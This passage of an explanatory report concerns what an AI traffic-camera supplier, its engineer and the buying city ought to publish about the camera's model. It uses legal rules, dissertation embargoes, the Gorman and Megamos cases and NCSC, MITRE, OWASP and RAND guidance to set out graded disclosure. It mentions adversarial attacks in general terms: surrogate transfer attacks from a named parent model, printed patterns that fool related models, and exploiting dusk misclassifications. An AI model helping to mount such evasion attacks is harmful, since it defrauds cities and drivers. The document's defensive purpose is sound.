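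Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes a similar approach.

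This rule is useful because it treats trade secrets and cybersecurity as separate grounds for redaction. Having to justify each redaction makes it harder for a developer to pass off one as the other, and investigators can check the justification against the preserved original. But the developer still decides what to redact, and readers cannot tell from the published version whether it chose well.

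Probably none of these duties would help the city with its cameras. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only models far larger than the camera's. The firm's model does one narrow job, so it is not a general-purpose model under EU law. Its parent model only recognises objects in pictures, so it probably is not one either. The EU's high-risk list includes safety components used in managing road traffic, but a camera that only works out a bill is unlikely to count.

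The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because it requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. But they don't have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers, and an ordinary SBOM may list the camera's software without naming the parent model. The city's surest way to get the name is to ask for it in the purchase contract.

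## Dissertations: duties to publish, embargoes and court cases

The city can bind the camera firm through a purchase contract, but it has no contract with the engineer who wrote the dissertation or the university that put it online. The firm can quickly rewrite its datasheet, but the dissertation stays as the examiners approved it. Once the dissertation is public, the firm has little say in who reads it.

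### Why universities insist on publication

Universities award doctorates for an original contribution to knowledge, and most take this to mean that other people must be able to read it. Germany is especially strict. Candidates there generally have to publish the dissertation before they may use the doctoral title, so a company that blocks publication also prevents its engineer from using the title. In Britain, the public funding body UK Research and Innovation expects the full text of dissertations it funds to be available within a year of the award, though it accepts that work with companies may need longer.

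Publication is also hard to undo. University repositories are meant to keep their copies permanently, and other libraries, search engines and readers make their own. Many American universities send dissertations to ProQuest, a company that sells access to them. If the camera firm noticed a problem two years later, the library might agree to hide its copy, but it could not recall the others.

The university wants published research and a degree that outsiders can check. The engineer wants to graduate, and later to show the work to employers. The firm, which may have paid for all of it, wants to keep competitors from copying the model. It may also want a patent, and in most countries it loses the right to one if the invention becomes public before it applies. Wanting a patent is a reason to delay publication rather than prevent it, because patent offices normally publish applications after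 18 months. None of the three has much reason to consider hauliers, and no one consults the city.

### Embargoes, annexes and sponsor review

An embargo delays access to the full text. ProQuest offers authors six months, one year or two years, and universities set their own limits. The title and abstract usually stay visible, so an embargo doesn't hide the parent model if the abstract names it.

An embargo can also come at the wrong time. Suppose the dissertation exposes the city to £20,000 in expected losses, spread evenly over the five years that the cameras are in use. A two-year embargo saves £8,000 if it begins on the day the cameras go up. But an embargo normally runs from the award of the degree or the deposit of the text. If the firm then takes two years to turn the engineer's prototype into a product, the embargo ends just as the cameras go up and saves nothing.

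A confidential annex is a separate document for the sensitive material, which the examiners read but the library does not publish. It can stay confidential for as long as the firm likes. The main text must still contain enough to earn a doctorate by itself, and its readers have to trust the examiners about the rest. The annex to the camera dissertation might hold the list of roads and the table of hyperparameters.

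A firm can also ask to read the draft before the engineer submits it. It may ask for more than it needs when the engineer cannot easily refuse. Stanford University's policy on openness in research deals with this by refusing projects that require secrecy, while allowing sponsors a short delay to comment or apply for a patent but no veto.

### Defence and export rules

The US Department of Defense labels technical documents with a letter that shows who may have them. The labels apply to unclassified documents too.

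| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible office approves |

Officials who choose B, C, D or E have to give a reason and a date, and name the office that handles requests. This system lets students at military institutions such as the Naval Postgraduate School write dissertations and theses that the public never sees. It works because the department controls the documents produced for it, a power the camera firm's city lacks.

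Ordinary university research in the United States has had some protection from such limits since 1985, when a presidential directive, NSDD-189, set the policy for federally funded fundamental research. Under it, agencies should leave results unrestricted as far as possible, and classify the work if they need to control it. The Export Administration Regulations also exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, unless they have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own confidential information or for patentable inventions if the delay is temporary.

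This gives universities a practical reason to refuse a sponsor's veto. If they accept one, the research may lose its exemption, and explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in the same laboratory can then count as an export. Most work on traffic cameras would not need a licence anyway. British and EU export rules have similar exceptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

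China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover deploying models abroad if the models contain restricted technology, but not access to a model through an API. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the full draft list of 40 additions, 14 of which are outright prohibitions. The prohibitions would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

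The Chinese exemption covers only what is already public, whereas the American one also covers research that someone intends to publish. A doctoral student in Beijing with an unpublished chapter on a restricted technology could not rely on the Chinese exemption.

### Sean Gorman's map of American cables

The best-known dispute over a dissertation was about fibre-optic cables, not AI. Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, mapped the cables of the United States and the businesses that depended on them. Blumenfeld (2003), in *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*, a front-page story in the Washington Post, reported that Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see whose lines ran into it. He also used mathematical models to find the links whose loss would do the most damage.

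None of his sources was classified. Blumenfeld reported that he had found the material on the internet, but four weeks later George Mason University (2003) said he and Laurie Schintler, an assistant professor, had also bought data from companies. Combining individually harmless records in the same way could identify the camera's parent model.

Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's head of cyberterrorism policy, said that Gorman should hand in the dissertation and get his grade, and that he and his professor should then burn it. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project a "cookbook" for exploiting the country's weaknesses. But the government relied on persuasion. The Homeland Security official was also trying to help the university's research centre get federal money. Kathleen Sullivan, dean of Stanford Law School, told the Post that a command to stay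 silent would have been unconstitutional.

The university decided that Gorman would publish only the general parts. He received his doctorate in 2004. According to Rappaport's *On the Map*, an article in the university's magazine, Gorman would publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive findings in a separate report. That report was in effect a confidential annex, with no announced end date for its confidentiality.

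Secrecy harmed Gorman's career less than he had feared. He had worried that nobody would hire an expert who could not discuss his expertise, but he published a book, *Networks, Security and Complexity* (2005), and in 2006 started a mapping company with two professors. The Department of Homeland Security became one of its main clients. The researchers did have to work in a locked room and take out their own rubbish, and when their computer crashed they froze the hard drive and smashed it. Other scholars could not check the detailed map.

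Showing the findings to people who could act on them had a real benefit and did not require publication. After Gorman and Schintler showed the map to technology chiefs from large financial companies, the industry planned an exercise with telecommunications firms that would simulate a cyberattack and a bombing.

Holding back the map may have prevented an attack, but nobody has identified a plot that failed for lack of it. Part of the secret came out later, when Durairajan, Barford and colleagues mapped the country's long-distance cables in *InterTubes*, starting from the maps of internet and cable companies. The Department of Homeland Security, which had been pleased that Gorman's full report would stay private, made the new map and its data available to researchers, according to *First Detailed Public Map of U.S. Internet Backbone Could Make It Stronger* (2015). Barford hoped that it would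 make the network more robust. The long-distance routes therefore stayed secret for about twelve years, and the links to particular businesses, which were the more alarming part of Gorman's work, may have stayed secret longer.

The camera engineer could divide the work as Gorman did, publishing the method and keeping the particulars separate. The dangers are less alike, because a cable stays in the same trench for decades and anyone who knows where it runs can cut it, while the camera firm may retrain its model next month.

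### The Megamos car immobiliser

In 2013, the English High Court became involved in a dispute about a research paper on Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that must correctly answer a coded challenge before the engine will start. Many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models used the chip. Three researchers from Radboud University in the Netherlands and the University of Birmingham had found several ways to defeat it.

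In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) took their description of the chip's functions, memory layout and messages from the manufacturer's product datasheet and a technical note. Neither document described the secret cipher, which the researchers found by reverse-engineering the software for the Tango Programmer, a key-making device that cost about €1,000. Bitdefender reported that the software had been on the internet since 2009.

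The researchers told the chip's maker about the weaknesses in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper in May and went to court, where Thales, the company behind the cipher, joined the case. On 25 June the judge granted an interim injunction, a temporary order until a full trial. He recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", as Communications of the ACM reported.

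The order covered key sections, but the researchers withdrew the whole paper. They replaced it with a notice under the same title, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2013), which included a hash of the text so that they could later prove what they had written. Verdult still spoke at the conference that August but did not describe the flaw.

The paper appeared in August 2015, after an agreement with Volkswagen, which had delayed it for two years. The researchers removed one sentence, which described part of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). Anyone willing to repeat their work on the software could presumably recover the missing information.

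The delay was bad for car owners as well as for the researchers. Two of the paper's three attacks exploited poor settings, such as keys with predictable digits, rather than the cipher itself. The paper explained how owners with the right equipment could block one of these attacks by changing a setting on the chip. Few drivers would have tried it, but for two years they could not read how. The case may also have discouraged other research. *Above the Parapets*, a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas, found that legal risks deter useful security research. The study was based partly on interviews with 36 researchers who had faced such risks in Britain or the United States. Because Park and Thomas chose people with this experience, their study cannot show how common the problem is.

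The delay may have prevented thefts. By 2015 the researchers understood that the industry had taken measures against the two attacks that relied on poor settings. But the chip's maker had known about the flaws for seven months before the injunction, and could have started on these measures without one. Fixing the weakness in the cipher required a new design, so most of the cars on the road in 2013 were just as exposed to it in 2015. Thieves may also have had the secret already. Before the research began, local police had told the team about unexplained thefts in which the police suspected the use of electronic devices that bypass immobilisers.

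Theft statistics do not settle whether the injunction failed. Insurance Journal's *Luxury Car Hacking Risk Widespread; Evidence Suppressed* (2015) put keyless theft at 42 per cent of stolen vehicles in London, but the makes that police considered most at risk were BMW and Range Rover, and neither is in the researchers' list of cars that used the Megamos chip.

A later dispute went more smoothly. Researchers from Birmingham and Bochum found another weakness in Volkswagen's keys in November 2015 and held talks with the company and a supplier in early 2016. According to Autocar, their paper estimated that about 100 million cars were vulnerable but left out the details needed for an attack.

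The usual argument for publishing is stronger in cryptography, the subject of the Megamos case. The researchers could tell carmakers to switch to AES, a public cipher that experts have examined for years, and they estimated that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more. The camera firm has no such replacement.

The legal argument may not apply here either. The injunction protected confidential information, because the judge thought the key-making software had probably revealed a trade secret improperly. In the camera case, the engineer learned the parent's name at work, and the firm may have approved the dissertation. If it did, it would struggle to call the name confidential afterwards. The city would have an even weaker case, because the name was never its secret. Volkswagen did not own the Megamos cipher either, but Thales sought the injunction with it.

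### China's restrictions on CNKI

Gorman and the Megamos researchers each faced pressure before publishing, whereas China restricted thousands of dissertations that were already public. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, holds an estimated 90 per cent or more of China's scholarly publications, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). In March 2023 China's internet regulator imposed new requirements on some of this material. From 1 April, foreign subscribers could no longer download the full text of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and one other type of content, as librarians complained in the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023).

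The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks, including Georgetown's CSET, had helped provoke the restrictions by publishing studies based on open Chinese sources. Fox News, summarising the Journal's report, named CSET's 2022 study *Silicon Twist*, about how China's military obtained advanced American-designed chips. The account depends on unnamed sources, so the motive is plausible but not established. This explanation also fits the restrictions badly in one respect, because *Silicon Twist* drew mainly on military purchasing records, not dissertations.

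CrossAsia's notice for library users, *Service Unterbrechungen bei vier CNKI Datenbanken* (2023), reported that CNKI described the suspension as provisional while it carried out a legal review. Three months later, foreign researchers were still looking for ways around the limits. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that one method worked only for people who could read Chinese and navigate Chinese websites.

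The suspension mostly hurt people with no interest in chips or weapons. It covered dissertations regardless of subject, so historians lost access along with defence analysts, and Chinese authors lost foreign readers. One scholar quoted in South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* doubted that the move was in China's interest, since foreigners without detailed information tend to assume the worst.

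No public evidence shows that the restrictions prevented harm to China. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* called the disruption a loss but said it would not stop the group's work, and CSET later published its large procurement studies of 2025 and 2026. Reuters could still use Chinese papers and patents for its 2026 report on military AI. Nobody can count the studies that may never have been written because a dissertation was unavailable.

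This case is closer to AI than the other two, because the suspended dissertations presumably include many about machine learning. The restrictions block only readers outside China, so a university in California loses access while a rival company in Shanghai keeps it. Anyone abroad can still get the dissertations through a willing contact in China. It is also unclear whether a dissertation that can be downloaded only in China counts as "already public" under the 2026 export rules.

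### Dissertations about AI models

There is no known court case or public dispute about withholding a dissertation on an AI model for security reasons. The nearest precedent in AI is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, but that was a company's own model and no university was involved.

Such conflicts may still happen without becoming public. A firm that reads a draft and asks for a table to be removed has no reason to announce it, and an embargoed dissertation looks the same in a library catalogue whether the reason was a patent, a book contract or concern about attackers. Firms may also rarely think about the question. An engineer's supervisor may worry about competitors and never consider that a customer's opponent could read the dissertation.

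Doctoral students in machine learning usually post their main results as papers long before they finish, which weakens every tool described here. An embargo on the dissertation may cover work that has been online for three years, though it can still protect details that the papers left out. For the camera firm, those details are worth discussing with the engineer, and the conversation has to take place before the examiners receive the text.

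## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

The camera firm can talk to its engineer in time only if somebody there knows the dissertation is coming and what to look for in it. The NCSC, MITRE and OWASP, a software security non-profit, offer guidance on this. An older method, designed for maps, fits model documents better in some ways.

### The NCSC's review process

The NCSC advises suppliers to begin by listing the kinds of material that need review, such as marketing material, privacy policies, academic papers and contributions to open-source software. The camera firm would add patents and conference talks.

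Machine learning practitioners, security staff, software developers and non-technical experts in the subject then look at each item. For the camera firm, the non-technical expert could be someone who has run a road-charging scheme. That person might notice risks the engineers would miss, for example that a haulier could exploit the confusion at dusk just by changing a delivery timetable.

The NCSC expects the review to include four assessments:

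1. The reviewers compare the information with known attacks, especially those in MITRE's catalogue that relied on public information.
2. They compare it with the weaknesses of their own system.
3. They consider how releasing it would benefit the organisation, the system or the wider community.
4. They decide whether the message is worth the security risk.

The supplier also briefs everyone who releases information, including non-technical staff, on the possible harm, which material needs review and how to review it. In 2022 the NCSC added that the briefing should suit each person's role. A marketing assistant has to know that a case study needs approval if it mentions a chip, but doesn't have to understand transfer attacks.

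The first assessment depends on choosing good comparisons. The NCSC suggests the Proofpoint and GPT-2 cases, but neither is much like the haulier's problem. Microsoft's exercise against its own new product, which started from a public base model, would be a better guide.

The four assessments also leave out what other organisations have published, so the reviewers could approve the case study that mentions the chip. No one from the city takes part in the review either. The firm could deal with both problems with little effort by inviting a customer to the review and keeping a folder of its customers' tenders and its suppliers' datasheets.

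The NCSC leaves each supplier to decide how much risk to accept. The 2022 version of its guidance recommended a risk assessment before a supplier confirms that it uses an open-source model or dataset. That advice applies directly to the datasheet's line about the parent model, but the NCSC dropped it from the revision.

### What MITRE and OWASP advise

MITRE lists two relevant countermeasures, and updated both on 31 July 2026. "Limit Public Release of Information" covers technical information about the AI in an organisation's products. It also covers locations, researchers' names and department structures, from which an outsider might infer technical details. For instance, if the camera firm's case study names the engineer, the haulier can use that name to find the dissertation.

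"Limit Model Artifact Release" covers the data, algorithms, architectures and saved models that an organisation uses in its products, or that are representative of those it uses. The prototype in the engineer's dissertation could count as representative.

MITRE does not explain how far to limit any of this or mention the benefits of publishing. A supplier that strictly followed the second entry could not release an open model that it also used in its own products. MITRE cites no evidence that either measure works, though it does acknowledge weaknesses in some of its other measures. For example, it warns that limits on queries may not stop attacks that need only a few.

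OWASP's *General controls* includes a measure called DISCRETE, which means minimising access to technical details that could help attackers. OWASP recommends treating those details as an asset. A firm would list and classify them and include them in staff training and risk analysis, so it would know which details were sensitive before anyone drafted a brochure.

Unlike MITRE, OWASP tells suppliers to weigh this measure against a competing one, AI TRANSPARENCY, which involves telling users roughly how the model works, how the developer trained it, what kind of data it learned from, where the data came from, how accurate it should be, and which security risks remain. OWASP describes this as abstract information, which suggests a rule of thumb that suppliers publish the general description and keep the details private. But the rule does not settle whether a supplier should name the image collection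 it used or say only that the data came from public image collections.

OWASP also sees an advantage in using technology that attackers know less well. If the camera firm chose an obscure parent model, the haulier would be less likely to guess it and would learn more from seeing it named in the datasheet. A firm that chooses an obscure model therefore has more reason to leave the name out. One drawback is that fewer outsiders will be looking for flaws in that model.

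OWASP has barely changed DISCRETE since May 2024. The main difference is that OWASP wrote then that transparency "requires" more openness about technical matters, and now writes only that it "may require" it. OWASP discusses the limitations of several neighbouring measures, or how far they reduce risk, but does neither for DISCRETE.

There is no known trial of DISCRETE, MITRE's two measures or the NCSC's process. A trial would have to compare attacks on suppliers that did and did not use them, and recorded attacks are probably too rare for that. A supplier can still test its own review on a small scale by checking whether colleagues identify the parent model less often from the edited documents than from the first drafts.

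### A test designed for maps

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies hurriedly took maps and other location data off their websites, with little guidance on what to remove. In RAND's *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 study for the government's mapping intelligence agency, Baker and colleagues proposed asking three questions in order:

- **Usefulness:** Would the information help an attacker choose or find a target, or plan an attack?
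- **Uniqueness:** Could the attacker easily get it from another source, or by looking at the target?
- **Benefits and costs:** Would restricting it improve security by enough to justify the loss to everyone else who uses it?

Information stays public if it would not help an attacker or is easy to find elsewhere. Officials need to answer the third question, usually the hardest, only about the remaining information.

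The researchers applied the first two questions to the 629 federal datasets they thought most likely to be sensitive. Fewer than 6 per cent looked useful to an attacker. Only four datasets, under 1 per cent, looked both useful and hard to replace, and none was essential to an attack. Agencies had withdrawn or restricted 39 of the datasets since the attacks, including those four. The researchers ranked the other 35 low or not at all, so the agencies seem to have restricted nearly nine unimportant datasets for each one that deserved a closer look.

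One example shows why so few passed the second question. A federal website gave the position of an offshore oil platform and the depth of the water. Nautical charts and a county website had the same facts, a diving magazine had described conditions around the platform, and the makers of a television series had filmed an entire episode on it.

These rankings were the researchers' own rough judgements, and they could not open two of the four datasets because agencies had password-protected them. The percentages also don't cover model documents, which may contain a much higher share of useful facts.

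The questions themselves apply well to AI models, because they match the second, third and fourth premises of the argument for publishing less. The first premise is settled once a reviewer can see the fact on the page. Querying the model is the equivalent of looking at the target. RAND also found that attackers who lack a detail can often change their target or method, as the haulier could by buying smaller lorries. It warned that restricting easily available information creates a false sense of security and distracts from better protection.

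The camera firm would need to make two changes to RAND's method. First, it should ask how useful a fact is when combined with other documents a reader could find. RAND accepted that combining sources could create sensitive information, but its study did not cover this. Second, when the firm looks for alternative sources, it should leave out its own documents, because it can change those too.

The Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across the US government, turned the questions into a decision tree. Under its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005), the organisation that produced the data decides whether to restrict them, and everyone else follows its instructions. In the camera case, the firm would decide whether to reveal which parent its product uses, and the contractor would do as the firm asked.

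An organisation that follows the tree records its reasons, and considers removing or blurring a sensitive detail before restricting access to the rest. FGDC also warns that security advisers tend to overestimate risks and seldom know what else is available, while outside users may benefit from the data more than the organisation that made them. The camera firm should therefore consult a buyer as well as a security consultant. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025) still offers the tree to airports as a model. Its continued use suggests that people find it usable, but does not show that it prevents attacks.

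### Different versions for different readers

A supplier doesn't have to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody. Under graded disclosure, it gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same model. The camera firm could write three versions:

- a public datasheet, which summarises what the camera does and how well
- a customer file, which cities and serious buyers receive under a confidentiality agreement
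- a full file for auditors and authorities, with everything else, including the hyperparameters and how many layers of the parent the firm retrained

The EU's AI Act divides information in a similar way, and RAND found older American examples. The Census Bureau publishes totals instead of individual households' answers. The Environmental Protection Agency let people read its worst-case analyses of chemical accidents in supervised reading rooms but not online. People who wanted certain records of archaeological sites had to prove their identity, give a reason and agree not to share them.

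The NCSC recommends the same approach for a model's outputs. An ordinary user sees only the answer, while an engineer who services the system sees more. Users who need some detail, but whom the supplier doesn't fully trust, could get a summary, less precise numbers or slower access.

The obvious weakness is leaks. If each customer has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* customers is

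1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 10 per cent with 10 customers, 63 per cent with 100 and 95 per cent with 300. A leaked file may not reach the haulier, and the firm can put a hidden mark in each copy to trace the source. It should still assume that a widely distributed file will get out eventually, so anything customers have no use for should stay in the full file.

Confidentiality agreements also exclude some people. A small town may have no lawyer to read one, and a university researcher can't usefully sign an agreement that forbids publishing the results. The firm could offer small buyers a standard one-page agreement. It could give researchers access if they agree to report any flaw privately and wait a fixed time before publishing. The firm would have no veto over publication. These options help only people who know the file exists and are willing to ask for it, so the datasheet should mention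 the file.

The public also can't check what it reads. If the firm states in the datasheet that an auditor found the camera 95 per cent accurate, a resident who has received a wrong bill has to trust the firm and an auditor that the firm paid. The firm should at least give the auditor's name, the date and the version tested in the datasheet. It could also publish a hash of the full file, as the Megamos researchers did with their paper. A court that later obtained the file could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since the hash was published, but not that it was true when the firm wrote it.

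### The camera firm's decisions

Suppose the firm is preparing documents for a new version of its camera and has published nothing about it yet. The first table gives answers to RAND's three questions for seven items. The answers are judgements that draw on the experiments and cases described earlier.

| Item | Value to an attacker | Other ways to learn it | Value to honest readers |
|---|---|---|---|
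| Parent model | High, unless the firm retrained every layer | Hard without a camera to test | High when someone finds a flaw in the parent |
| Architecture | Fairly high; it also hints at the parent | Guessing a popular design | Low for most buyers, high for researchers |
| Data sources | Low for evasion; higher for poisoning if the firm will download them again | Taking similar pictures | High for auditors and researchers |
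| Accuracy by condition | Moderate; it shows where to look for errors | Comparing bills with journeys | Very high for buyers |
| Known failures | High, and exploiting them may take no skill | The same, for a large fleet | Very high if the city can respond |
| Chip | Low alone, but it narrows down the parent | Opening a camera | Low, except for maintenance |
| Customer names | Needed to connect the product with a target | Contract notices, the logo on the camera | Moderate; buyers want references |

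The second table gives a decision for each document. The full file contains everything.

| Item | Datasheet | Customer file | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Leave out | Name and version | Compare several, without identifying the product's |
| Architecture | Leave out | Include | Include for every model compared |
| Data sources | Countries, times of day, kinds of vehicle | Names, numbers and known gaps | Names and numbers, with the list of roads in a confidential annex |
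| Accuracy by condition | By vehicle type, and for day and night | Full breakdown | Full breakdown for the prototype |
| Known failures | General warning at first, details later | Details and remedies at once | Details, after customers have had time to respond |
| Chip | Leave out | Include | Name the laboratory's hardware only |
| Customer names | Include, if they agree | Include, with contacts | Leave out unless needed to explain the data |

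Whether to name the parent model is a close decision. Under the invented figures given earlier, telling only customers is the best choice unless most of the firm's buyers read only the datasheet. If the firm retrained every layer, or if its tests showed that hiding the name hardly affected an attack's success, it should publish the name.

A dissertation that concealed its parent model would be almost useless to other researchers, because they could not repeat the work. The engineer can avoid this by reporting results for several public models in full, so that readers can reproduce all the experiments without knowing which model the firm sells. The engineer has to plan for this at the start, because a student who has spent three years on one model cannot add five more in the final month.

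The firm can be more open about its data, because the haulier could take similar photographs anyway. Before naming the free image collection, the firm should save its own copy and record a hash of each picture, so that later tampering cannot affect the next version. The list of roads is a minor item, and the firm could let the engineer publish it if the examiners objected to an annex.

Customer names are useful to the haulier, but hiding a city's name would achieve little because cities generally have to announce who won a large contract. Residents also have a good claim to know who supplies the cameras used to bill them. A private customer, such as a port that uses the cameras at its gates, might reasonably ask not to be named.

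### Known failures

RAND thought that restricting location data seldom achieves much, except when the information reveals a weakness that is neither obvious nor widely known. The confusion between large vans and small lorries at dusk fits this description for a haulier with one lorry, though a haulier with forty might discover it from the bills.

The haulier can use the sentence to decide when to send small lorries, and the city can use it to decide when to check the pictures. Suppose that the city needs twelve weeks to install lamps, and that until then hauliers who knew of the problem would cost it £1,500 a week. If the firm told everyone at once, the city could lose up to £18,000. If the firm told the city first, staff could start checking dusk pictures within days, and the details would be of little use to hauliers by the time they were public.

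The firm should therefore tell its customers immediately, put a general warning in the datasheet (such as "less accurate in poor light") and set a date for publishing the details, perhaps 90 days later. Waiting for every customer to finish could delay publication indefinitely. Cities that are still choosing a camera can get the details in the customer file before they sign.

The firm should also consider who loses from an error. When the camera classifies a lorry as a van, the city loses money and the haulier gains. When it classifies a converted van as a lorry, the van's owner pays too much and needs to know about the problem in order to appeal. Publishing this second kind of error would help hauliers little, beyond perhaps hinting that the model relies on height. The firm should therefore publish these errors at once, even if it delays the others. Withholding them on security grounds would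 mainly protect the firm and the city from refund claims.

Some failures have no remedy. For example, a printed pattern might fool every model built on the same parent model, and the firm might have no fix by the deadline. It could then reasonably keep the pattern confidential for longer, while telling the public that such patterns exist and customers what to look for. Secrecy is harder to justify once a lorry carries the pattern on the road, because other hauliers can copy it.

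The NCSC encourages organisations to share what they learn from attacks, and notes that they can usually share enough to help others even after removing sensitive details. The camera firm could publish an account of how the city noticed the fraud, without a picture of the pattern.

### Review dates and contract terms

A decision to withhold something needs a date for reconsidering it. FGDC expects such decisions to change as people understand the risks better, as the data lose value and as other ways of getting the information appear. It scheduled its own guidelines for review within five years. A camera firm should reconsider much sooner, ideally whenever it retrains the model, changes the parent model or learns of a new kind of attack. Once the last camera built on an old parent is out of use, naming that parent does little harm, and researchers could still learn from the disclosure. The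 firm should first check that its new model does not descend from the same parent.

The city can't rely on the firm to do any of this voluntarily. The NCSC tells organisations that buy models and data to hold the suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, but offers no contract terms. The city's contract could require the supplier to:

- provide the customer file before the city signs, and update it whenever the parent model changes
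- report new failures to the city within five working days, and before announcing them publicly
- show the city any planned publication that describes its cameras, and allow ten working days for comments
- accept a share of the losses if it breaks these terms
- let the city show the file to auditors, authorities and drivers who appeal against a bill, and publish faults itself after an agreed delay

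The last term protects the city from its supplier, which might otherwise use the confidentiality agreement to hide a camera's faults. The third lets the city comment but gives it no veto, because a city could use a veto to hide its mistakes, and a university might refuse to work with the firm if the city had one.

The contractor has to put matching terms into its own contract with the camera firm. The firm then has to do the same with its engineer and, as far as the university allows, with the university. Each extra contract makes the terms harder to enforce. FGDC acknowledged this problem with mapping data but offered no solution beyond urging later users to respect the original restrictions. The parent model's maker has signed nothing, so it can still list the camera firm among its users.

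A penalty can compensate the city for a leak but can't make the information secret again. A small town also has little power to demand any of these terms from a supplier with hundreds of customers. Towns would have a better chance if several bought together or if they used a standard contract from central government.

### When a detail is already public

The datasheet for the firm's current camera already names its parent model. The firm can delete the line, but copies will survive in buyers' inboxes and web archives. After an agency restricted one of the four most sensitive datasets, RAND's researchers found an old version on an archive site.

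Deleting the line might still stop a haulier who searches for ten minutes, but probably not one whose AI agent routinely checks archives. It would also hide the name from buyers who can use it. Unless the name appeared only briefly or somewhere obscure, the firm should leave the datasheet as it is and assume that attackers have read it.

The firm should then test the camera against attacks made with a surrogate built from that parent, and tell the city the result. If the camera does badly, the firm can retrain more layers or switch to another parent, and the city can add a check on number plates in the meantime. The firm should avoid publishing details that would make the parent's name more useful to an attacker, such as how many layers it left unchanged.

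If the firm changes the parent model, the old datasheet could mislead a city as well as the haulier, for example when someone announces a flaw in the old parent. The firm should therefore mark the datasheet with the versions it covers and tell its customers the new parent's name.
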